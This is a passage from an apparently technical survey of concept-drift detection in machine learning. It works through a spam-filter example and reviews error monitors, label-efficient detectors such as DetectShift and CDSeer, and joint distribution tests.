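A defender of error monitors can reply that operators want fewer mistakes and needn't care what caused them. This is convincing in deployment 3, where retraining would halve the error rate whatever the cause. In deployment 5, retraining would produce the same rule again, so the monitor saves the operator some work by not raising an alarm.

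But the error rate can mislead even in decisions about retraining. It rises to 18% in deployment 1, although no rule for these two kinds of message would do better. Conversely, suppose that payment requests fall to a quarter of mail, 60% of them are now legitimate, and plain messages are never spam. The filter's error rate is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, the same as in training. Letting everything through would reduce it to 0.10, but the monitor would give the operator no reason to retrain.

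Whether to discard the old training data also depends on what has changed. Hinder and colleagues (2022) conclude that a change in the inputs alone is no reason to discard it for nearest-neighbor models or decision trees, which are flexible enough to fit old and new inputs together. It can be a reason for support vector machines and linear regression.

An error count also gives every mistake equal weight. In deployment 5, spam reaching users doubles from 5% to 10% of all mail, while legitimate mail blocked by the filter falls from 10% to 5%. The total stays the same, but users would notice the difference. Some monitors therefore track the two kinds of mistake separately. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* describes one that tracks the rates of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. This monitor could detect the change in deployment 5, where the filter's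 hit rate falls from 88.9% to 81.8% and its false-alarm rate from 18.2% to 11.1%.

It would also respond to the covariate shift in deployment 1, where the hit rate rises to 97% and the false-alarm rate to 47%. It would detect nothing in deployment 4, because label shift changes the input-label relation without changing either rate.

An error monitor gives only indirect evidence about whether a label's meaning has changed. Suppose a classifier perfectly reproduced the pre-2017 criteria for hypertension. Once doctors labeled patients by the new guideline, the classifier would be wrong about the 13.7% of adults in the survey who met only the new criteria, and the error monitor would soon raise an alarm. But a faulty blood pressure device could trigger the same alarm. And if the monitor's labels came from staff who still used the old cutoff, the recorded error rate would stay at zero.

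### Late and missing labels

After 1,000 stable messages, DDM needs about 100 labeled messages to detect the change in deployment 3. If each label arrives 10,000 messages late, the filter makes about 2,500 extra mistakes before the first informative label arrives. If labels arrive immediately but only 1% of messages are labeled, the filter makes about as many extra mistakes, because collecting 100 labels takes 10,000 messages.

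Alencar and colleagues tested 15 detectors with immediate and delayed labels. They used seven synthetic streams of 100,000 examples each, with a change every 20,000 examples, and repeated each setup 30 times. In a demonstration on one stream, a decision tree that restarted whenever ADWIN raised an alarm was right 81.12% of the time with immediate labels and 66.33% with delayed ones.

When labels arrived up to 10,000 examples late, most of the detectors still found all four changes on most streams. On the MIXED stream, DDM and ADWIN each raised a median of four alarms, with median delays of 10,074 and 10,032 examples. Almost all of this delay was the wait for labels, so a more sensitive detector would hardly have reduced it. A detector based on the Wilcoxon rank-sum test also found all four changes and appeared to have almost no delay, but only because it raised about 2,400 alarms.

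STUDD typically detected none of the changes in five of the seven streams, as expected if those changes left the inputs much the same.

With 99% of labels missing, DDM and ADWIN typically found no changes on three of the seven streams. DDM still found all four changes on MIXED, but raised a median of 378.5 alarms. The alarm counts are hard to interpret because the Wilcoxon detector's median was over 1,700 on every stream, even though 1% of 100,000 examples is only 1,000 labels. The low detection rates are probably more informative.

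### Retraining without a detector

*The Window Dilemma* questions whether stream classifiers need drift detectors at all, including those that track errors. It illustrates how much depends on the choice of window with measurements drawn from a normal distribution whose mean rises from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. A detector that splits this period in the middle compares an average of about 2.5 with one of about 7.5, so it underestimates the change by half. A later split gives a better estimate of the latest distribution but a worse one of the earliest. Choosing the right split would require already knowing how the data had changed.

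The paper also argues that researchers usually cannot verify an alarm on real data, because the true times of change are unknown. Better accuracy does not prove that a detector works, because frequent retraining can improve accuracy by itself. The same problem weakened the ranking by Lukats and colleagues.

To test this, the researchers compared 22 methods on 11 real or partly real data streams. Some methods restarted a simple classifier when DDM, ADWIN or an input-only detector signaled drift, while others restarted it at fixed intervals. They also tested random forests (combinations of many decision trees) that were retrained on a schedule without a detector. A lower median rank is better.

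| Method | Uses a drift detector | Median rank |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, restarted by DDM | Yes | 14 |
| Naive Bayes, restarted by ADWIN | Yes | 16 |
| Naive Bayes, restarted at fixed intervals | No | 12 |
| Hoeffding tree, restarted by DDM | Yes | 9 |
| Hoeffding tree, restarted by ADWIN | Yes | 12 |
| Hoeffding tree, restarted at fixed intervals | No | 13 |
| Random forest, retrained on recent data | No | 4 |
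| Random forest, retrained on all data so far | No | 3 |
| Adaptive random forest | Yes | 2 |

Retraining at fixed intervals worked better than either error monitor for naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, but worse for the Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive. The choice of classifier mattered more than the choice of detector. The adaptive random forest ranked best, but it could learn from every new example, while the plain forests had to wait for the next scheduled retraining. When both followed the same schedule, the plain forest retrained on all data was more accurate than the adaptive one on eight of the 11 streams.

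These results are a good reason to try scheduled retraining before adding a detector, at least where labels arrive promptly and computing is cheap. However, Hinder and colleagues found that restarting a model too often reduced its accuracy on streams without drift. The comparison also measured only accuracy, so detectors may still be useful to someone who needs to know that the data have changed, and *The Window Dilemma* itself calls for methods that find where and how they changed.

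Knowing this matters most when the old labels no longer apply. On the study's insect stream with abrupt changes, the forest trained only on recent data was 69.8% accurate, compared with 63.2% for the forest that kept all its data. On the stream with incremental changes, the figures were 58.4% and 55.0%. In deployment 3, a filter that retrained on all its mail would keep marking payment requests as spam until it had received one and a half times as many new ones as old ones. With 10,000 old payment requests, that would take 15,000 new ones, and the filter would get 70% of those wrong.

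## Testing the input-label relation with labelled samples

An operator can check whether its old labels still apply by comparing how often the same kind of message gets each label in two periods. In training, 80% of payment requests were spam. If only 30% of a large new sample of payment requests are spam, the input-label relation has changed, regardless of any change in the mix of messages or the filter's error rate. With three kinds of message, this takes little more than counting. It is harder when inputs are continuous and no two are alike, because the operator then has to decide which messages to compare.

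### Independence of label and time

Let T be the period a message comes from, old or new. Hinder and colleagues proved that there is no real drift exactly when the label is independent of time, given the input:

P(Y | X, T) = P(Y | X)

In deployment 1, spam rises from 45% to 66% of all mail, so the label alone is some evidence of when a message arrived. But 80% of payment requests and 10% of plain messages are spam in both periods, so the label adds no evidence once the input is given, and the condition holds. It fails in deployment 3, where 80% of payment requests are spam in one period and 30% in the other.

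The theorem can also be stated in terms of prediction. Without real drift, knowing the date can't improve the best prediction from the input, for any bounded quantity calculated from a message and its label. Suppose half of a labeled sample comes from training and half from deployment 3. The best single forecast for payment requests is a 55% chance of spam, with a mean squared error of 0.2475. A forecaster who also knows the date would say 80% or 30%, depending on the date, and have an error of 0.185. If the second half came from deployment 1 instead, knowing the date wouldn't reduce the error.

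Hinder and colleagues also proved that the joint distribution of inputs and labels drifts exactly when the inputs, the relation, or both drift. They therefore suggest first using a general change detector to find when something changed, then testing whether the relation changed. The universal detector described earlier can handle the first step. No universal method exists for the second, but it is easy for a few known kinds of message.

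### How many labels the comparison needs

Suppose the operator knows that the old spam rate among payment requests was p₀ = 0.8 and wants an 80% chance of detecting a new rate p₁, using a two-sided test at 5% significance. The usual approximation for the number of labeled payment requests is

n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

| New spam rate among payment requests | Labeled payment requests needed | Random messages to label if half are payment requests | Random messages to label if 1% are payment requests |
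|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, as in deployment 3 | 6 | 12 | 600 |
| 55%, as in deployment 4 | 24 | 48 | 2,400 |
| 75% | 530 | 1,060 | 53,000 |

The approximation is rough for very small samples, and exact binomial probabilities give 7 instead of 6. If the operator also had to estimate the old rate from a sample, detecting the fall to 75% would take about 1,090 labeled payment requests from each period.

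The last column shows how much labelling is needed to detect a change confined to rare inputs. An operator who suspects that the change affects payment requests can label only those and avoid most of this work. Without such a suspicion, the operator must sample every kind of message and test each at a stricter significance level, as in the Bonferroni correction.

Label noise is much of the reason this test needs many labelled samples. Without noise, a few can be enough. The 2017 hypertension guideline changed the diagnosis for 13.7% of adults in the survey. For a classifier that works from blood pressure readings, the old criteria fully determined the label, so a single reading of 135/85 labelled "hypertension" would contradict them. If doctors apply the new criteria without mistakes, a random sample of 11 patients has an 80% chance of including at least one whose diagnosis changed.

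### Why no test works for every continuous distribution

Hinder and colleagues draw on a theorem that Shah and Peters published in 2020. Suppose a test of conditional independence has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for every continuous distribution in which the independence holds. Then its chance of detecting any given violation is also at most 5%, however large the sample.

A simple construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose the filter's input is a sender's reputation score with unlimited decimal places, the relation has changed, and some test detects this 80% of the time from 1,000 labeled messages. Now imagine a different world:

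1. Divide the range of scores into cells so narrow that two of the 1,000 messages will almost never fall into the same one.
2. For each cell, draw a period and a label at random, with the probabilities they have in the original world at that score.
3. Give every message in the cell that period and that label.

In the second world, the score determines the label, so the date adds no information about the label and there is no real drift. But a sample with at most one message per cell looks just like a sample from the first world. The test will therefore raise a false alarm about 80% of the time, averaged over all possible outcomes of the random draws. A larger sample doesn't help, because the cells can always be made narrower to match.

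In this second world, old and new mail never share an input, so every score presents the same problem as a QR-code message. Real scores are unlikely to behave this way, but a test has to assume that they don't. The problem doesn't arise if inputs are discrete and recur often enough, because the operator can then compare old and new labels for the same input.

The operator can also assume smoothness, meaning that similar inputs have similar label probabilities, and compare labels within bins of neighboring inputs. But wide bins can make a covariate shift look like a concept shift. Suppose the cutoff for hypertension is a systolic reading of 140, and a bin contains readings from 130 to 149. If half of the readings in the bin are at or above 140, half have the label "hypertension". If patients' readings later rise and 70% of those in the bin are at or above 140, the share with that label rises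 to 70%, although the cutoff is the same. Narrower bins reduce this error but soon contain too few examples. In one experiment, Maia Polo and colleagues used bins only up to four features, because five would have left fewer than two examples per bin.

A third option is to assume a particular class of models. For example, conditional independence is testable for Gaussian distributions. Hinder and colleagues recommend a class rich enough to learn every distribution the operator expects, but small enough to learn quickly. This is sensible, but the result then depends on those expectations being right.

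### DetectShift

DetectShift, the method of Maia Polo and colleagues, uses labeled examples from both periods to measure how much the relation between inputs and labels has changed. It trains classifiers to tell old examples from new ones using the input and label together, the input alone, and the label alone. Each classifier's odds that an example is new, corrected for the sizes of the two samples, estimate how many times more common such an example has become. The average logarithm of this ratio over new examples estimates the KL divergence. By the two factorisations given earlier, subtracting the input divergence from the joint divergence gives KL(Y|X), and subtracting the label divergence instead gives KL(X|Y).

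With perfect estimates, the mail filter's deployments would give these values (rounded separately, so some sums are slightly off):

| Deployment | Joint distribution | Inputs | Relation, Y given X | Label frequencies | X given Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: more payment requests | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.089 | 0.104 |
| 3: payment requests mostly genuine | 0.291 | 0 | 0.291 | 0.138 | 0.154 |
| 4: less spam | 0.138 | 0.064 | 0.074 | 0.138 | 0 |
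| 5: more spam of both kinds | 0.041 | 0 | 0.041 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

The zeros identify the kind of shift. Only deployment 1 has a zero for the relation, and only deployment 4 has one for X given Y, so deployment 4 is a label shift. Deployment 5, which leaves the filter's error rate unchanged, has a small but positive value for the relation. Deployment 2 is missing because DetectShift assumes that each period could have produced any example from the other, and QR-code messages violate this assumption.

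Real estimates are never exactly zero, so DetectShift also needs a measure of what chance could produce. For the inputs, it shuffles the marks "old" and "new" and recalculates the statistic. Shuffling these marks would not work for the relation, because it would also erase any difference in the inputs. DetectShift instead estimates a single relation Q(y|x), keeps the inputs as they are, and draws new labels from Q many times. The p-value is

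p = (1 + number of simulated values at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of simulations.

This test's false-alarm rate is at most the significance level plus the expected total variation distance between labels drawn from Q and labels drawn from the true relation, over the whole test sample. Suppose Q gives payment requests a 79% chance of being spam when the true chance is 80%. For 1,000 payment requests, the distance is about 0.31, so at a 5% significance level the limit is about 36%. For 10,000, the distance is about 0.79 and the limit is about 84%. The actual false-alarm rate may be much lower, but the limit is useful only if Q gets more accurate as the test sample grows.

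Maia Polo and colleagues tested DetectShift in simulations, drawing inputs from a normal distribution and each label from one centered on its input. They then shifted the inputs, the input-label relation, or both. With 2,500 training and 2,500 test examples from each period, each test raised an alarm about 5% of the time when its own kind of shift was absent, and almost always when that shift was large. With 500 examples, DetectShift had clearly more power to detect concept shift than the alternatives they tried, including one that used bins. These results don't contradict Shah and Peters, because conditional independence is testable for Gaussian data.

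The result was less clear in a test on real credit records, which covered one million Brazilians from August 2019 to May 2020. The label was whether a person would fall 30 days behind on a debt within the next three months. The inputs drifted away from those of the first month throughout the period. From February 2020, the gap between the total shift and the shift in the inputs widened, so a larger share of the total lay in the relation between inputs and label. Maia Polo and colleagues speculate that banks' relief measures during the pandemic, such as longer payment periods, were responsible. If so, these measures changed how likely people with the same credit history were to fall behind, and the five input features did not include them.

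In another experiment, they mixed handwritten digits from the USPS collection into digits from the MNIST collection. DetectShift found a change in the images but not in their relation to the labels. Weighting the training examples for covariate shift then improved a simple classifier, as expected from this diagnosis. However, each test sample had only about 310 images, so the failure to detect a change in the relation is weak evidence that it was exactly the same. Oda's warning about datasets whose inputs are easy to tell apart applies here too.

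When only the class frequencies were changed in three larger image and text datasets, DetectShift detected shifts in every distribution it tested except X given Y. A detected shift in Y given X is therefore not enough to conclude that a label's meaning has changed. The result for X given Y can show whether a change in label frequencies would explain the shift.

### Attributing a loss of accuracy

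An operator may care less about the size of a shift than about how many extra mistakes it causes. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky divide the increase in error into three terms. Let R_train(x) be the model's error rate on input x under the old relation and R_use(x) its error rate under the new one. E stands for an average over inputs from the training data, the later data or the shared distribution described earlier, which favors inputs common in both:

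increase in error = [E_shared R_train − E_train R_train] + [E_shared R_use − E_shared R_train] + [E_use R_use − E_shared R_use]

In the first bracket, only the inputs change, and the increase comes from hard inputs that were already in the training data. In the middle bracket, the inputs stay fixed and the relation between inputs and labels changes. The last bracket covers inputs that were rare or absent in training.

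For example, suppose payment requests rise to 80% of mail and only 30% of them are still spam. The filter's error rate goes from 15% to 58%. Payment requests make up 68% of the shared distribution, and the calculation is:

| | Average error | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Training inputs, old relation | 15.0% | |
| Shared inputs, old relation | 16.8% | 1.8 points |
| Shared inputs, new relation | 51.0% | 34.1 points |
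| Later inputs, new relation | 58.0% | 7.0 points |

Most of the loss comes from the changed relation, so collecting more old mail or reweighting it would help little. The split depends on the inputs used for the comparison. The changed relation would account for 25 points with the training mix and 40 with the later mix. The shared distribution is a reasonable choice because it gives most weight to inputs that have labels in both datasets.

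One can estimate the middle averages by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, using equal numbers of each. Each old example then gets a weight equal to the estimated probability that its input is new, and each new example gets a weight equal to the estimated probability that its input is old. If the old and new inputs did not overlap at all, every weight would be zero and the comparison would be impossible. In deployment 2, the entire increase is in the last bracket, because QR-code messages have no weight in the shared distribution.

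The middle term measures the harm from a changed relation, so it can be zero even when the relation has changed. It is zero in deployment 5, where the relation has changed for both kinds of message. In the West Virginia case described earlier, the term made up a substantial part of the loss, but if it had been zero, the relation could still have differed between the two states.

### How often the relation changes

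The best evidence on how often the input-label relation changes comes from tabular data. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets, using more than 86,000 model configurations, and found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most prevalent kind. This is a reason to doubt methods that assume covariate shift by default, at least for tables. Five datasets are not a representative sample of deployments, so we can't conclude from them how often the relation changes in general. Tables with a few dozen columns also omit much context, and a missing variable can make the relation change. The digit images, where the picture nearly determines the label, showed no detectable change in the relation.

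The inputs and the input-label relation typically change together, according to a common view repeated in *Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018). *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) describes an exception from the telecommunications company Ericsson, where a model used router measurements to predict whether a network would become congested within the next hour. Equipment upgrades changed the relation between the measurements and congestion twice in a month, but according to the researchers the inputs did not drift, so an input-only detector had nothing to find.

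### Asking for labels after an unlabeled alarm

Yu and colleagues tried to use fewer labels by asking for them only when a change is suspected. Their two-layer detectors run an input-only test all the time. When it raises an alarm, people label the examples around the suspected change, and a second test uses those labels to confirm or reject it.

In one version, the first layer tracks the classifier's uncertainty, which is the distance between its probabilities and a fully confident answer. For the mail filter, this distance is 0.28 for a payment request and 0.14 for a plain message. If the average rises by more than the Hoeffding bound, the detector requests labels for examples from before and after the suspected change. The second layer trains one classifier on the older half of these examples and tests it on the newer half, then does the reverse. It confirms the drift if either error rate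 is unusual compared with the error rates from random splits of the same examples.

On seven of the eight synthetic streams in the study, this version needed labels for 13% to 35% of the examples. It did about as well as DDM, which needs all the labels, and sometimes better. On USENET1, a real stream, it detected every change with 31% of the labels, and the classifier it updated was 85% accurate, compared with 57% without updates.

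The second layer can remove false alarms, but it can't recover changes that the first layer misses. Yu and colleagues show this on the eighth stream, 4CR, where the input-label relation changes but the inputs don't. Their detectors never raised an initial alarm on this stream, so they used no labels. DDM, which used all the labels, found most of the changes.

The mail filter would have the same problem in deployment 3, where its average uncertainty stays at 0.21. The detector would also miss deployment 4, where average uncertainty falls to 0.19, because the first layer responds only to increases.

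In deployment 1, average uncertainty rises to 0.25, which triggers a request for labels. A filter trained on the older mail would misclassify 18% of the newer mail, compared with 16.5% for random splits. With enough labels, the second layer would confirm this difference as drift, although the input-label relation hasn't changed. The other version of the method would do the same, because it tests each feature together with the label. Labels reduce false alarms in these designs, but neither second layer isolates P(Y|X).

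### Labeling a few examples all the time

Pham and colleagues avoid the need for an initial alarm. Their detector, CDSeer, keeps asking for a small number of labels whether or not the inputs have changed:

1. Group the latest 1,000 inputs into clusters of similar examples.
2. Ask an expert to label one example from each cluster, and keep the 15 newest labels.
3. Spread these labels to similar unlabeled examples.
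4. Train a second model, the inspector, on the result.
5. Compare the inspector's predictions with those of the deployed model, and pass the mismatches to an error monitor such as the Page–Hinkley test.

CDSeer resembles STUDD, which also counts mismatches between two models. But STUDD's student learns only from the deployed model, while CDSeer's inspector learns from new labels, so the proof about input-only detectors doesn't apply to CDSeer.

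The next table compares it with ECHO, an earlier method that requests labels when the model is unsure, and with a Page–Hinkley test that used every label. Each dataset had two concept shifts and no change in the input distribution. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of real changes detected.

| Dataset | Page–Hinkley, all labels: precision, recall | ECHO: precision, recall | Labels ECHO used | CDSeer: precision, recall | Labels CDSeer used |
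|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router data from Ericsson | 100%, 50% | 14%, 100% | 48% | 71%, 100% | 0.6% |
| SEA | 100%, 100% | 50%, 50% | 100% | 62%, 80% | 0.6% |
| Sine | 100%, 50% | 100%, 50% | 0.03% | 48%, 80% | 0.6% |

On the router data, CDSeer made 80 requests for labels in a month, compared with 22,459 for ECHO. Pham and colleagues also tested it on a change close to a redefinition. They took a classifier that sorted clothing photographs into tops and other items, and moved two of the five kinds of top into the other category after 4,000 of the 10,000 test images. CDSeer detected the change in all five runs, with labels for about 1% of the images and a precision of 62.5%.

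The evidence is weaker for the three public datasets without known changes. For these, the researchers treated the alarms of a fully labeled Page–Hinkley test as the true changes, so CDSeer's precision of 15% to 30% mostly measures how well it agreed with that test.

CDSeer assumes that examples in the same cluster have the same label. For the mail filter, suppose plain messages and payment requests form two clusters, and CDSeer gives every message in a cluster the most common of that cluster's stored labels. In deployment 3, the inspector would soon label most payment requests as legitimate, and CDSeer would raise an alarm. In deployment 5, the most common label stays the same for both kinds of message, so CDSeer would probably miss the change. It would often miss the change in deployment 4 too, where 55% of payment requests are still spam.

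A few labels also affect many predictions. If four of seven stored payment requests happen to be legitimate, the inspector may contradict the filter on hundreds of messages, and the error monitor then counts each disagreement as separate evidence. This may be one reason for CDSeer's false alarms. If an operator labelled 0.6% of payment requests at random, every 1,000 requests would yield about six labels, roughly enough to detect the change in deployment 3. Detecting a fall to 75% takes 530 labels, which would require about 88,000 payment requests. Clustering can't make up for the shortage of labels, because it doesn't reduce the noise within a cluster.

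### Joint tests in current practice

Health care has strong reasons to check the input-label relation, but monitoring is still uncommon there. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They argue that hospitals should use formal tests with known error rates instead of occasional manual checks.

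Their test for concept drift compares the joint distribution of inputs and labels before and after deployment. It isolates the relation between inputs and labels only if the inputs haven't changed, which they state as an assumption. In deployment 3 the assumption is true, so a significant result would correctly indicate a changed relation. In deployment 1 the test would also give a significant result, because the joint distribution has changed there as well. A separate test of the inputs can show that the assumption is false, but it can't show whether the relation has also changed.

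Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that standard two-sample tests can't test a conditional distribution directly. They propose testing for label shift first, and for concept shift only if they find none. But a concept shift often changes the label frequencies too. In deployment 3, spam falls from 45% to 20% of mail, so the first test would detect label shift and the procedure would stop without testing for concept shift.

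They suggest testing P(X|Y) separately for each label when both may be present. The test would rule out label shift in deployment 3, where payment requests fall from 89% to 75% of spam and rise from 18% to 44% of legitimate mail. But it would not distinguish concept shift from covariate shift, since P(X|Y) also changes in deployment 1.

They also propose comparing the joint distribution of inputs and whether the predictions are correct. This improves on tracking the average error because it could detect the offsetting changes in deployment 5. But with two labels and a fixed model, the input and whether the prediction is correct together determine the label. The test therefore uses the same information as a comparison of inputs and labels, and a covariate shift can trigger it too.

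Joint tests can work on very large datasets. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) injected four types of artificial drift into a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol and compared five joint tests on it. A fast approximation of MMD did best, detecting 80.4% of strong drift with a false-positive rate of 3.2%. A feature-by-feature Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm every time, because columns resembling identification numbers differed between the samples whether or not there was drift. None of the tests was reliable when the injected drift flipped fewer than 0.6% of labels.

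These tests also compare P(X, Y), not P(Y|X), so an alarm doesn't show whether P(X) or P(Y|X) has changed. The Trendyol table had no column of real outcomes, so the researchers constructed an artificial label from other columns. They note that in deployment the model would supply the label. With a fixed model, the joint test would then depend only on the inputs and couldn't detect a pure concept shift.
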